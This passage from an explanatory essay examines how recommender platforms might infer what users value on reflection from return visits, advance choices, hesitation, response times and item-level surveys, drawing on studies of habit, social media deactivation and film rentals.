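Longer sessions would make estimation even harder. The simulated sessions had at most six items, whereas the woman with the short-video app watched ninety in an evening. The average of ninety varied videos is much the same from one night to the next, and the method can learn her tastes only from differences between sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the items the user engaged with most. That would increase the differences, but it would also make the estimate depend on engagement again.

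Nobody appears to have published a test of the method on real usage logs. Agarwal and colleagues say that theirs was untested in the real world when they wrote, and they present it as an approach to explore. They still expect it to give better "directional" information about utility than engagement signals do, even if the model is only approximately correct. Their reason is that earlier studies found a correlation between utility and long-term retention. That correlation concerns whether people stay with a platform, whereas the method assumes that the return visits prompted by a worthwhile session are spread over a longer time than those prompted by a moreish one. A platform could check this assumption by asking users about a sample of sessions and comparing their answers with the return visits that followed.

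## Whether coming back shows that a user is glad of the time spent

Methods that infer value from return visits all rely on roughly the same argument. In the long run, people go back to what serves them. Impulses also bring people back, but their effect soon fades. So if a session makes someone more likely to return weeks later, it probably gave them something they value on reflection.

It doesn't quite follow that a user who keeps coming back is glad of the time spent. Even if people go back to what serves them, a ranking system can infer value from return only if nothing else keeps people coming back for long. Impulses may fade, but a user may still return for months out of habit, because her friends are there, because her phone keeps buzzing or because she has nothing better to do.

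These other causes of return do not always mislead a ranking system. If a user opens the app at eight every morning whatever she watched the night before, we can't learn anything about the videos from the visit, but it doesn't favour any of them either. In a Hawkes model, it adds to the base rate. The ranking goes wrong when one of these causes is stronger after some kinds of video than after others.

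### What the supporting studies measured

Agarwal and colleagues cite two studies, one from Netflix and one about outrage in the news, as evidence that utility correlates positively with long-term retention. Neither study shows that people who were glad of the time they spent came back more often.

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, describe how Netflix judged changes to its recommendations. They argue that because revenue came only from a monthly fee and members could easily cancel, maximising revenue was "fairly equivalent" to maximising the value members received. They infer this from the business model and do not report asking members what they valued. They observed that improvements in viewing time were "strongly correlated" with improvements in retention, but they give no coefficient. Viewing time is also the kind of engagement signal that Agarwal and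 colleagues want to replace, and gripping programmes could produce this correlation as easily as worthwhile ones.

Netflix's way of testing also made exceptions hard to find. When a change seemed to raise retention but not viewing, the company tended to attribute the gain to chance and repeat the test, and the gain usually disappeared. This was sensible because retention is noisy. If half the members stay, a test needs about two million people in each group to detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points. Still, a change that led people to watch less and value the service more would at first have looked like chance too. Keeping a subscription is also different from opening an app. Only a few per cent of members left each month, many of them because a payment had failed, so staying did not require much of a decision.

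The other study, by Ashley Muddiman and Joshua Scacco, tested whether outrage puts readers off. According to News Co/Lab's *outrageous clickbait content can deter long term engagement study finds* (2019), 1,535 people read headlines and articles about immigration or banking regulation on a fictional news site. Those who saw an outrage headline rated their desire to engage at 2.59 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for the others. Trust and credibility ratings each differed by less than 0.1. The results are consistent with the argument, but the differences are small and based on what people said after one reading. Because the site was fictional, the study could not show whether anyone would still visit it months later.

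### Habits that outlast an impulse

Habit is a problem for the argument because it can turn a brief impulse into a lasting effect. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tested this with about 2,000 American adults who installed an app that recorded their screen time. For three weeks, they paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. The group still used these apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

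The payments had ended, so Allcott and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to habit, meaning that using an app today increases demand for it tomorrow. The decline from 19 to 12 minutes corresponds to a half-life of about four and a half weeks, although an estimate based on only two averages is uncertain. The later reductions add up to 55% of the original one. If habit works equally in both directions, each extra minute of use leads to about half a minute more over the following six weeks.

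The unwanted minutes at the end of a moreish session may also build a habit. If they do, moreish content will bring the user back weeks later, and a method that treats slow effects as utility will count that return in the content's favour.

The participants predicted their phone use after the payments quite accurately, which makes it less likely that they were surprised to find they preferred using their phones less. They may still have discovered this, in which case the lasting reduction reflects a considered judgement.

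Allcott and colleagues also let randomly chosen participants set daily time limits for each app. Changes took effect only the next day, and in most cases participants could not override a limit immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, yet 78% set ones that constrained them, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. If choices made in advance reflect people's reflective preferences, these participants did not endorse some of their use. They estimate that permanently removing self-control problems would reduce use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. This is more than twice the effect of the limits because using the apps less now would also weaken the habit later. The estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how habits decay. The Hamilton Project, which published the policy brief *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), gives the share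 as about one-third, but the evidence comes from the same experiment, which ran in 2020.

On these figures, self-control problems explain less than a third of use. Coming back to an app could therefore be a reasonable sign that it has some value for its users. But a ranking system has to compare videos within the app, which is harder, and the use that people would rather avoid is probably not spread evenly across them.

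The experiment measured minutes, not visits, so time limits might have shortened sessions without affecting how often people opened the apps, and opening an app could still be a considered decision. But another result makes this less plausible. Participants knew three weeks in advance whether they would be paid to cut their use. Someone who took habit into account would have started cutting down early, to make the paid reduction easier. Participants cut down early by at most 12% of what the model predicts for people who fully attend to habit. Their forecasts show that they understood how habit works, but they seem to have ignored it when they picked up their phones.

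Allcott and colleagues recruited their volunteers through Facebook and Instagram ads at the start of the pandemic, and the sample was not representative of American adults. When they reweighted it to resemble the population more closely, the estimated effect of self-control problems increased.

### Coming for a message and staying for the feed

A user may have a good reason to open an app and still regret what she does there. In *Reflect, not Regret*, Cho, Choi and colleagues (2021) studied when and why people regret using particular features. They point out that social media apps combine nearly essential features, such as Instagram's direct messages, with addictive ones, such as its recommended posts. They found that recommendations placed beside a feature people use actively, such as Instagram's Suggested Posts next to Search, distract users from what they came to do. Short items such as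 Facebook's Watch Videos keep users watching "just a bit more".

Suppose a woman opens an app to answer her sister's message, then watches forty minutes of celebrity gossip and regrets it. The same thing happens every day for as long as her sister keeps writing. The log shows gossip sessions followed by return visits, so a method based on return times could easily rate gossip as having lasting value for her, even though the messages brought her back every time.

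A platform could compare visits that begin with a message to those that begin in the feed, but people who write a lot of messages may differ from those who don't. A better test would move messages into a separate app for a random group of users. If those users stopped returning to the feed after seeing gossip but kept returning after science videos, the messages had been inflating the estimate for gossip.

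Regret is an imperfect measure, because people can feel guilty about a good rest. This objection applies less to Cho and colleagues' evidence about distraction, which concerns what people had meant to do when they opened the app.

### Returning to an app one would rather abolish

Even a user who acts on neither habit nor impulse may wish the platform did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The main samples contained 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. Participants chose repeatedly between keeping their account active and deactivating it for various sums, knowing the researchers might carry out one of those choices.

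Bursztyn and colleagues found that the average TikTok user wanted $55 to deactivate their account on their own, and the average Instagram user wanted $47. When asked about all participating students at their university deactivating together, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay for it. On average, users would have paid $24 for a joint deactivation of TikTok and $6 for one of Instagram.

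These answers are consistent once we include how much users lose by being left out. If a world without TikTok is worth $0 to the average user, a world with TikTok is worth −$24 to her if she uses it and −$79 if she is the only one who doesn't. Using it is $55 better than staying away, so she keeps returning, and she can do so after careful thought. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users why they were still on the platforms, the most common reason they gave was fear of missing out.

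Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with map apps, and the average user still valued the product when everyone would lose it together. A general dislike of phones or technology companies therefore probably does not explain the results for TikTok and Instagram. Selection is a bigger concern, because only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The share among all users is therefore probably lower than in the main sample, but still large.

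A ranking system must take the platform's existence as given, and since the user's friends are there, she may be glad she visited. Frequent returns would then be fair evidence that visiting was better than staying away, but not that the platform had improved her life, because part of what she gains is relief from a problem the platform itself creates.

### Separating the other causes of return

Other people's presence can also distort the ranking of individual videos. If a user returns to see what her friends have posted, she may watch more of whatever they share, and those videos will seem to bring her back. Bursztyn and colleagues found that participants wanted 29% less money to leave TikTok, and 21% less to leave Instagram, when they considered leaving after the other students had also received an offer to deactivate. The study measured the value of an account, not how often people visited.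 To isolate the effect on return times, a platform could pay randomly chosen groups of friends to take a break, then compare how often the people they left behind returned after watching the same videos.

Notifications are easier to test because the platform controls them. Suppose users return on average 0.5 times in the week after a video that starts an argument in the comments, and 0.3 times after a repair clip. The argument video appears more valuable, but each reply to a user's comment sends a notification that may bring the user back. The platform could withhold these notifications from a random group. If that group returned 0.2 times after the argument video and 0.3 times after the repair clip, the repair clip would rank higher. Some notifications carry news that the user wants, so the test would show whether notifications cause the visits, but not whether the user is glad of them.

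Users return more often when they have fewer good alternatives. Bursztyn and colleagues note that they surveyed students during the summer break, when it was harder to meet in person, and that this may have made social media more valuable to the students. Allcott and colleagues' surveys suggest that the pandemic increased screen time without clearly affecting self-control problems. In such periods, a visit may be worth more to the user even though the videos are no better than before. A model that ignores this will overrate whatever the platform was showing at the time. An experimenter could offer some users a good alternative, such as a free audiobook subscription, and see which visits disappear. The remaining visits would be better evidence of what the content itself contributes.

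The time of day misleads in the same way as the commuter's boredom in the previous section, because it affects both what a user watches and when she next opens the app. Someone who watches gossip at lunch and documentaries before bed will return sooner after the gossip, regardless of which she values more. The platform could check this by randomly swapping which of the two it shows her at each hour. If the time until she returned still depended on the hour and not on the content, her schedule would explain the difference.

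### Retention as a training reward

Recommender designers often try to get users to return without asking why they do. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote in 2015 that Netflix built its algorithms to maximise both retention and viewing over a period of months. Researchers have pursued similar aims with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards that may arrive long after the action that earned them. Agarwal and colleagues point out that such work assumes that users act in line with their utility.

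*Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019) tests a recommender in a simulation with 1,000 users and 5,000 items, where the probability that a user stays depends on how varied her recommendations are. The recommender learns how much variety makes users browse further and return sooner. But the simulated users have no impulses that conflict with their considered wishes, so the experiment cannot show whether a system that learned to bring real people back would do so by serving them well or by encouraging a habit.

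Using return visits as a reward also makes measurement errors more serious. If arguments bring people back through notifications, a system that only measures return visits will overrate arguments. A system trained on return visits will show more arguments, which leads to more notifications and more visits that seem to justify showing them.

Whether a return shows that a user is glad of the time spent depends heavily on how long the designer waits before counting it. Next-day return is quickly available for every user, but it gives a lot of weight to impulse. With the strengths and decay rates that the previous section used to compare a moreish session with a useful one, the moreish session directly triggers 0.46 visits within a day and the useful one 0.35. After the first day, the moreish session triggers only 0.04 more and the useful one 0.15. A system that rewarded returns within a day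 would therefore wrongly choose the moreish session. Next-day return may also be poorly related to what users say about their time. In one case, their answers about whether content was "worth your time" did not improve predictions of next-day return.

Whether a user comes back also depends on the format of the content. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt note that a film may occupy a viewer for one evening, while a series with sixty hour-long episodes may occupy her for several weeks. She might love the film and not return the next day, or only half like the series and come back every evening to find out how it ends.

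Measuring retention over months reduces the influence of impulses and cliffhangers, but it is slow and gives little information about individual items. Netflix's tests typically ran for two to six months. New members had a free first month, so the company could not measure their retention accurately until a month after the last of them had joined. By then, each member had watched many programmes, any of which might have influenced the decision to stay. Random assignment can show that one version of the whole service retains more people, but attributing the difference to particular programmes requires further assumptions.

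A longer wait does not remove habit either. With a half-life of four and a half weeks, about a seventh of a habit would remain after three months, but only in someone who had stopped using the app, because daily visits keep renewing it. To see what users return to once habit has weakened, a platform could pay a random group to stay away for a couple of months and then record which content they sought out when the payments ended.

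## Reading advance choices, hesitation and speed of decision

Return visits take days or months to accumulate and depend on much besides the content. Other timing signals are available as soon as a user chooses something. A platform can compare what users pick for later with what they pick for now, look for signs of hesitation, or measure how quickly they decide. These signals have the advantage of being tied to a particular item, but each has more than one plausible explanation.

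### Choosing for later and choosing for now

One working definition of a person's reflective preference is what she chooses in advance. To apply it, a researcher offers people the same options for today and for a later date, and sees which options they choose less often as the date approaches.

Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999), in *Mixing virtue and vice*, studied real choices between "highbrow" and "lowbrow" films, made for the same evening or in advance. According to Laibson's lecture *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2010), the 24 films included *Schindler's List* and *Four Weddings and a Funeral*. The lecture reports that 66% of people chose a lowbrow film for the same evening, 37% for the following Wednesday and 29% for the Wednesday after that. It does not give the number of participants, so it is hard to say how precise these shares are.

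Laibson explains the reversal with a model in which people count any future benefit at a fraction of its value, here one half. Suppose *Four Weddings* gives a benefit of 7 when watched, while *Schindler's List* gives 4 when watched and another 4 later. Someone choosing for tonight prefers *Four Weddings* by 7 to 6, because the later benefit counts as only 2. Someone choosing for next week counts every benefit at half, since all of them are in the future, and prefers *Schindler's List* by 4 to 3.5.

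A desire for variety may account for some of the difference. *Diversification Bias* (Read and Loewenstein, 1995) found that people who pick several goods at once for later choose a wider mix than people who pick each one just before consuming it. Someone choosing films for three evenings at once might add a serious one to avoid three comedies. Read and colleagues predicted both this effect and the effect of delay, and their results confirmed both. They left open whether choosing all at once or one at a time comes closer to what people really want.

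Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for the same conflict in the records of Quickflix, an Australian DVD-by-mail company. The data covered 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals over four months in 2006. Customers listed the films they wanted, received three at a time and paid no late fees. They therefore chose films days or weeks ahead, but decided that evening which of the discs at home to watch.

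Milkman and colleagues placed films on a scale from "want" to "should" using ratings of short-term and long-term benefit from 145 American volunteers, covering 500 of the company's films. They predicted scores for the remaining titles from genre, age rating and other attributes, which explained only 44% of the variation in the ratings.

Customers kept "should" films slightly longer. A film one standard deviation higher on the scale stayed out 2% longer on average. For two films near opposite ends, a wartime documentary and *Alien vs. Predator*, the predicted difference was 17%, or about a day and a half. Milkman and colleagues also examined 11,964 pairs of films that customers had rented one after the other. Customers returned the later film first in 13.3% of pairs when the earlier film was more highbrow, and in 11.3% when the earlier film was less highbrow.

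These differences are too small to classify single choices. In the Quickflix data, a platform that treated every reversal as a sign that the neglected film was the virtuous one would have been right in about 54% of cases, compared with 50% by guessing. The signal could be useful only when averaged over many choices.

Besides procrastinating, customers might hold a film because they like it enough to watch it twice or are saving it for the right mood. Milkman and colleagues asked 121 people who had rented DVDs why they had returned films out of order. About 65% answered that the "want" film had been more appealing at the time, 31% that they had been saving the "should" film for the right mood, and 4% that they had liked the "should" film too much to send it back. The holding effect also shrank as customers gained experience, by more than a third for each additional standard deviation of rentals.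 Milkman and colleagues take this as evidence that customers were learning to control a bias, since they would have no reason to unlearn a sensible habit. But customers might also learn to predict their moods better, and then need to keep fewer films in reserve.

The results by genre raise another doubt about holding time. Raters gave documentaries by far the highest "should" scores, but with other attributes held constant, customers kept them only about 1% longer than other films, which could easily be chance. Raters did not clearly see foreign films as more virtuous, yet customers kept them about 5% longer, perhaps because subtitles take more effort at the end of a working day. Holding time may partly measure how demanding a film is, regardless of its long-term benefit.

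### What a watch-later list could add

A video app with a "watch later" button can collect similar data without an experiment by recording which videos a user saves, which she plays immediately, and which saved videos she eventually watches. If she saves most of the science videos she sees but plays mostly gossip, the difference suggests that she would like to watch more science than she does. The app should compare videos of similar length, because someone on the bus may save a forty-minute film only because she doesn't have time to watch it then.

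An unwatched item on the list is hard to interpret. The woman who saved a clip about fixing a tap may have called a plumber instead. She may also have saved a lecture on Byzantine art because she likes to think of herself as someone who watches such lectures. Saving requires no sacrifice, whereas a Quickflix customer who ordered a film gave up one of her three places. Even so, Crooked Timber's *More on Netflix* (2004) quotes a renter who had ordered several "virtue" films at a time and attributed this to knowing that the viewing would come later.

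A systematic shift from serious films to light ones does not prove that users are acting on impulse either. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, examine what researchers can infer when people choose once in advance and again after they may have learnt something new. Suppose a documentary is worth 10 to a user when she is rested and 2 when she is tired, while a comedy is always worth 5. She expects to be tired on 60% of evenings. In advance, the documentary is worth 5.2 on average, so she saves it. On the 60% of evenings when she is tired, she watches the comedy instead. If many such people chose films for tonight and for next week, 60% would pick the comedy for tonight and nobody would pick it for next week. Their choices would look much like those of Laibson's impatient choosers, even though their plans and wishes did not conflict.

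Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2019) object more generally to treating a choice of pleasure over usefulness as a failure of self-control. On their view, to call the choice of the comedy a failure, a platform would need to know that it went against the user's own goals or that she expected to regret it. Her advance choice is some evidence about those goals, unlike the label "highbrow".

### Signs of hesitation

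A user who hesitates over an item may reveal doubt that her eventual click doesn't show. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) define hesitation as uncertainty that requires extra effort before the user decides whether she is interested. They call it *tolerance* if she then continues with an item after realising that she doesn't want it.

Two surveys of visitors to a Chinese website for software developers yielded 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses. Among respondents, 94% had hesitated over something a system recommended. When asked about spending considerable time on an item and then finding it uninteresting, 59% reported frustration, annoyance or a sense of wasted time, and 70% expected to stop using the platform if this kept happening.

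The surveys show that hesitation is familiar to respondents, but they are weaker evidence about its consequences. Respondents answered yes-or-no questions that described a disappointing experience and asked whether they would dislike it. People often keep using apps they predicted they would abandon. Developers may also differ from other users, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge.

Zou and colleagues measure tolerance in behaviour logs because the logs do not record doubt. On Taobao, a shopping platform, they count a click as tolerance if the user doesn't then buy the item, add it to her cart or save it as a favourite. On Kuaishou, a short-video app, they count a view as tolerance if the user watches a smaller percentage of the video than she usually does. Neither rule uses the pause before a click, when hesitation in their sense would occur.

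The Kuaishou rule will also count some views as tolerated for nearly every user. Unless a user watches the same share of every video, some of her views will fall below her average, even if she loved them all. If she watches 100%, 100%, 90%, 30% and 30% of five videos, her average is 70% and the last two count as tolerated. But one of those may be a repair clip that showed her the right valve in the first twenty seconds.

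On both platforms, users who showed more tolerance one week were more likely to be less active the next. For Taobao, this could partly be an artefact, because Zou and colleagues measured tolerance by the number of clicks that led nowhere and activity by the total number of clicks. A user who browsed unusually heavily one week, perhaps while looking for a sofa, would score high on both and would probably browse less the following week even if she had enjoyed it. The Kuaishou analysis is less prone to this problem because it uses the average share of each video watched.

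Zou and colleagues provide better evidence from an online experiment. They changed the training data for one list of recommendations on a Chinese video platform with tens of millions of active users. The ranking model had previously been trained to count every click as a success. In two groups, they labelled tolerated clicks as failures. In two others, they still labelled these clicks as successes but gave them less weight the further the user's viewing fell below her average.

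Suppose the model predicted an 80% chance that a user would click, and she clicked but soon left. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. If the click is labelled a success, the penalty is 0.22, and the model raises its estimate for similar videos. If the click is labelled a failure, the penalty is 1.61, and the model lowers its estimate sharply. If the click is labelled a success but given half weight, it still raises the estimate, but half as strongly.

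| Treatment of tolerated clicks | Change in next-day retention | Change in time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, first group | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| Failures, second group | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| Weak successes, first group | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| Weak successes, second group | +0.58% | −1.77% |

Each group contained 80,000 users and ran for seven days, with control groups of similar size. Zou and colleagues give no margins of error, and the daily changes in retention ranged from −1.82% to +2.70%. In the best group, the daily variation implies a standard error of about 0.34 percentage points, so even its 0.67% gain is not clearly distinguishable from zero. But across all four groups, retention was higher than in the controls in 21 of the 28 daily comparisons, which makes a small real gain likely.

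We would expect higher retention with less viewing if the new model removed videos that users had been watching without wanting them. The change might also have favoured short videos, which are easier to finish and would reduce viewing time whether or not users valued them more. We cannot distinguish these explanations using next-day retention, since it also rises when content draws people back on impulse. Zou and colleagues did not measure satisfaction or regret in the experiment, so the deployment supports discounting shallow clicks as a way to raise retention, but we do not know whether users felt better about how they spent their time.

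### When a fast choice means a strong preference

In the surveys, 60% of respondents agreed that ordering a familiar product directly, without much hesitation, showed greater interest. Psychologists formalise this idea with the *drift-diffusion model*. In this model, a person choosing between two options gathers noisy evidence about which she prefers and keeps a running total, which rises when the evidence favours the first option and falls when it favours the second. She chooses the first option if the total reaches a threshold *a*, and the second if it reaches −*a*.

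The average speed at which the total moves is the *drift* v, which is larger when she values one option much more than the other. If the total starts at zero and the random noise has a standard size of 1, the model gives

P = 1/(1 + e^(−2va))

E[decision time] = (a/v) tanh(va)

where P is the probability that she picks the option she values more, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. The table uses a threshold of 1, measures time in seconds and adds 0.3 seconds for seeing the options and moving a thumb.

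| Drift | Share of choices for the preferred option | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 1.29 seconds |
| 1 | 88% | 1.06 seconds |
| 2 | 98% | 0.78 seconds |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.55 seconds |

Response times help most when choices have almost stopped varying. A platform would need hundreds of choices to tell 98% from 99.97%, but it could detect the difference between 0.78 and 0.55 seconds from a few dozen. The model also gives a simple way to estimate the strength of a preference. A platform can score each choice +1 for one option and −1 for the other, then divide the average score by the average response time minus the 0.3 seconds. The result is v/a, which for the third row is 0.964/0.482, or 2.

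Speed has the opposite meaning in the dual-process account. Suppose the woman with the short-video app sees a gossip clip beside a science clip and taps the gossip after 0.8 seconds. In the diffusion model, this is a typical time for someone with a drift of 2, who would choose the gossip on 98% of such occasions. Suppose instead that her impulsive taps take 0.8 seconds on average and go to gossip, while her considered taps take three seconds and usually go to science. The same tap then probably came from System 1. A ranking system would give this tap extra weight under the diffusion model but discount it under the dual-process account.

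If she faced similar pairs many times, her slow choices would help tell the two accounts apart. In the diffusion model above, she picks gossip 98% of the time whether she decides quickly or slowly, while in the dual-process account her slow choices mostly go to science. But a small change to the diffusion model produces this second pattern too. If the running total starts 60% of the way to the gossip threshold, perhaps out of habit, and drifts towards science at a speed of 0.5, she picks gossip 62% of the time overall but only about 27% of the time when she takes more than 1.5 seconds. A single process with a head start can therefore look like two systems, and we would still need a reason to call the head start an impulse and the drift a considered wish.

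### What response times can prove

Even when no choice is impulsive, the option a user picks more often may not be the one she values more on average. Suppose her tastes fluctuate, so that in 60 of 100 choices she prefers gossip by a margin of 1, and in the other 40 she prefers science by a margin of 3. She chooses gossip more often, but science is worth 0.6 more to her on average. An analyst who sees only her choices could not discover this without assuming something about how her tastes fluctuate.

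Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) show in *Time Will Tell* that response times can replace that assumption, provided people decide faster when the difference in value at that moment is larger. Their test compares how often the user has chosen each option within every possible time limit. If she has chosen gossip more often at every limit, she values it at least as much as the alternative on average, however her tastes fluctuate. They describe this condition as a weaker form of first-order stochastic dominance, a standard way of ranking whole distributions instead of averages.

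Choices made within one second are those in which the difference in value exceeded some amount. If more of these choices are for gossip than for science, large differences in favour of gossip are more common than equally large ones in favour of science. If this holds at every time limit, it holds for differences of every size, so the average difference can't favour science.

The user with 60 choices for gossip fails the test. Her choices for science come from larger differences, so she makes them faster. Within the first second, she might have chosen science 35 times and gossip only 10 times, and gossip overtakes science only when her slower choices are counted. The test therefore does not show that she prefers gossip, which is the correct result in this case.

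If the fluctuations are symmetric, response times can also reveal a person's preferences between pairs of options she has never faced together. Under a stricter assumption, they can predict how often she would choose each option. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that such predictions are remarkably accurate. Economists have since applied the approach to choices between gambles, and have used it to recover preferences when the presentation of the options has distorted people's choices. Feeds present a similar problem, because autoplay and placement favour some items over others.

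A preference that passes this test may still be reflexive. The test treats a fast choice as evidence of a large difference in value, an inference that conflicts with the dual-process account. If System 1 chooses gossip within a second and System 2 chooses science more slowly, gossip could pass the test at every time limit even though the user would wish she had chosen science. The test establishes only her average preference at the moment of choice, provided that speed reflects value.

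Feeds also provide unreliable response times. A slow connection or a long title delays a tap, and a user may put her phone down to stir a pot. In an autoplaying feed, she sees one clip and decides whether to swipe it away without knowing what will replace it, rather than choosing between two visible clips. To get reliable times, researchers would have to show some users two clips side by side and start timing once both had loaded.

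### Repeating the choice after a delay

The two accounts of a fast tap predict different results if the user chooses again. A platform could test them by showing a random group of users the same pair of clips a second time, some immediately and others after a wait. The immediate repeat is necessary because people with fluctuating tastes sometimes switch even without a wait.

Suppose users who tapped gossip within a second choose it again 90% of the time when the platform asks straight away. If they choose it only 55% of the time after the wait, while slower users hardly change, the fast taps were often impulsive. If the fast users still choose gossip 90% of the time after the wait, while slower users change their choices more, speed was a sign of strong preference. The platform could use either result to decide how to weight fast taps from people who weren't in the experiment, at least for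 similar content.

A platform can make users wait before they choose a clip or between choosing and watching it, and the two waits may have different effects. A pause before choosing gives the user time to think, but a gossip clip will still start as soon as she taps it. A delay before viewing removes the immediate reward. Laibson describes an experiment in which 60% of very thirsty people preferred some juice immediately to twice as much in five minutes. When the choice was between juice in 20 minutes and twice as much in 25, only 30% took the smaller amount. To test whether immediacy drives fast taps, a platform could ask one group of users to choose a clip to play in 20 minutes, and have another group pause before choosing a clip to play immediately. If the second group kept choosing gossip while the first switched to science, the cause would be immediacy rather than lack of thought.

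A short delay leaves less time for new information than a week on a watch-later list, but some can still arrive. The user may have become tired during those twenty minutes, for example. Researchers can deal with this by asking her in advance whether she would like one of the options removed. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, did something similar in a laboratory, tempting participants with a story they could read during a tedious task. Toussaert asked them whether they preferred to have access to the story, then used a random mechanism to carry out their preferences, so some who wanted it removed still faced the temptation.

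The user who expected to be tired on 60% of evenings would refuse such an offer, because with both films available she watches the documentary when rested and the comedy when tired, for an average value of 7. Without the comedy she would get 5.2. Someone who expects the comedy to tempt her away from a documentary she would rather have watched may accept. Her acceptance does not prove that she would have given in, because Toussaert points out that people may restrict their options even when they expect to resist, to spare themselves the effort. A refusal proves even less, since a user who doesn't foresee the temptation has no reason to want the comedy removed.

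## Asking users about single items

When a user taps a gossip clip within a second, a platform can only guess from the timing why she chose it. It could instead show her a card after the clip with the question "Was this video worth your time?", which she could answer with one tap. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, call this an item-level survey, as opposed to a survey about the platform as a whole.

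*Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) argued for asking users at a time when designers increasingly relied on behaviour. Clicks were more plentiful than ratings, and designers often ignored what users said they wanted when it conflicted with users' behaviour. Ekstrand and Willemsen recall a talk by Neil Hunt, co-author of the account of Netflix's methods discussed earlier. Hunt pointed out that the company's key metric, whether people watched films, could not distinguish a user who got value from the service from one who was addicted to it.

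Ekstrand and Willemsen give two possible explanations for a user who says one thing and does another. She may not understand her own desires, in which case the system should go by her behaviour. Or she may be unhappy with her behaviour, in which case recommendations based on it will reinforce what she wants to change. They don't offer a test for telling which explanation applies to a given user.

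The usual reply is that answers are cheap talk, the economists' term for statements that have no direct consequences for the speaker and don't bind them to anything. A user who says she would like more documentaries gives up nothing by saying so and may only want to look good, whereas watching ninety videos takes up her evening. Ekstrand and Willemsen themselves quote Xavier Amatriain, who drew on experience at Netflix and elsewhere, as saying that behavioural signals are "almost always" better than explicit ones.

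But designers mostly judge a recommendation by how users respond to it, and past clicks unsurprisingly predict later clicks better than answers do. If the aim is to find wishes that behaviour doesn't express, an answer isn't wrong just because it doesn't match behaviour. When answers have no consequences, users also lose most reasons to lie, apart from the wish to look good. A platform could measure how much that wish matters by giving answers consequences, much as Bursztyn and colleagues did when they told students that one of their choices might be carried out. It could tell a random group of users that their next answer will decide what the feed shows for an hour. If many of them stopped asking for documentaries once they would actually get them, the cheap-talk objection would have some force.

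### Which items to ask about

YouTube asks users to rate videos they have watched. This makes sense, since users can't say whether an unwatched video was worth their time, but the answers then cover only videos they chose to watch. Suppose an app shows a user 100 science videos and 100 gossip videos. She plays 10 of the science videos and finds 9 worthwhile, and she plays 60 of the gossip videos and finds 30 worthwhile. In a survey of watched videos, science would score 90% and gossip 50%. This would not show that she would have found 90% of the skipped science videos worthwhile, because she may have skipped them for good reasons.

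Asking about skipped videos fills part of this gap, but the question has to change. A user who skipped a video can say from the title and first few seconds whether she would want to see a video like it, but not whether it was worth watching. The platform can ask about skipped videos less often than watched ones if it records how often it asks about each. If it asks about one in 1,000 watched videos and one in 5,000 skipped ones, each answer about a skipped video should count five times as much as one about a watched video in an average over everything it showed.

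Within each group, the platform should pick items at random. Cunningham and colleagues note that a small fraction of users and items often accounts for most engagement, and that some people use controls such as "see less" far more than others. Random questions also reach people who never use these controls, and they are harder to manipulate because a creator can't arrange for his friends to be asked about his video. Random sampling still misses items the ranking never shows, including niche items for enthusiasts the platform hasn't identified.

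### Wording decides what the answer measures

Suppose the woman with the dripping tap watches an eight-minute video on Friday about replacing a washer. The presenter mumbles, but on Saturday she fixes the tap. On Sunday she might answer five questions about the video as follows.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did you enjoy it? | 2 out of 5 | The presenter was dull |
| Did it interest you? | 3 out of 5 | She needed the information but doesn't care about plumbing |
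| Was it worth your time? | 5 out of 5 | It saved her the cost of a plumber |
| Do you want to see more like it? | No | The tap no longer drips |
| Do you regret watching it? | No | She would do the same again |

All five of her answers are honest, but each would change a ranking system's results differently. If engineers trained the system on enjoyment, it would rank the video low. If they trained it on worth, it would rank the video high but might then show her plumbing videos for a week. Training on whether she wants to see more would avoid those extra videos but treat the most useful video of her week as a failure. She would answer the regret question the same way for any harmless clip she has already forgotten, so that question can identify bad items but not good ones.

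A gossip clip at half past eleven could produce nearly the opposite pattern, with high marks for enjoyment, low marks for worth and some regret. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, enjoyment is close to the value of the video itself, while worth also takes into account the outside option, which at that hour is sleep. Wanting to see more is a kind of advance choice. A platform that wants to measure reflective preference therefore has good reason not to ask only about enjoyment, but it still has to choose among the other questions. Asking about "regret" is risky, because the word may prompt the guilt that makes tired people think badly of a restful evening.

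Platforms have found that small changes in a question's wording affect users' answers. Several participants in the workshop on which Cunningham and colleagues based their paper had often found that users answered differently when asked whether a post angered them than when asked whether it would anger others. They saw similar differences between asking users whether they liked a post and whether it was good for the world.

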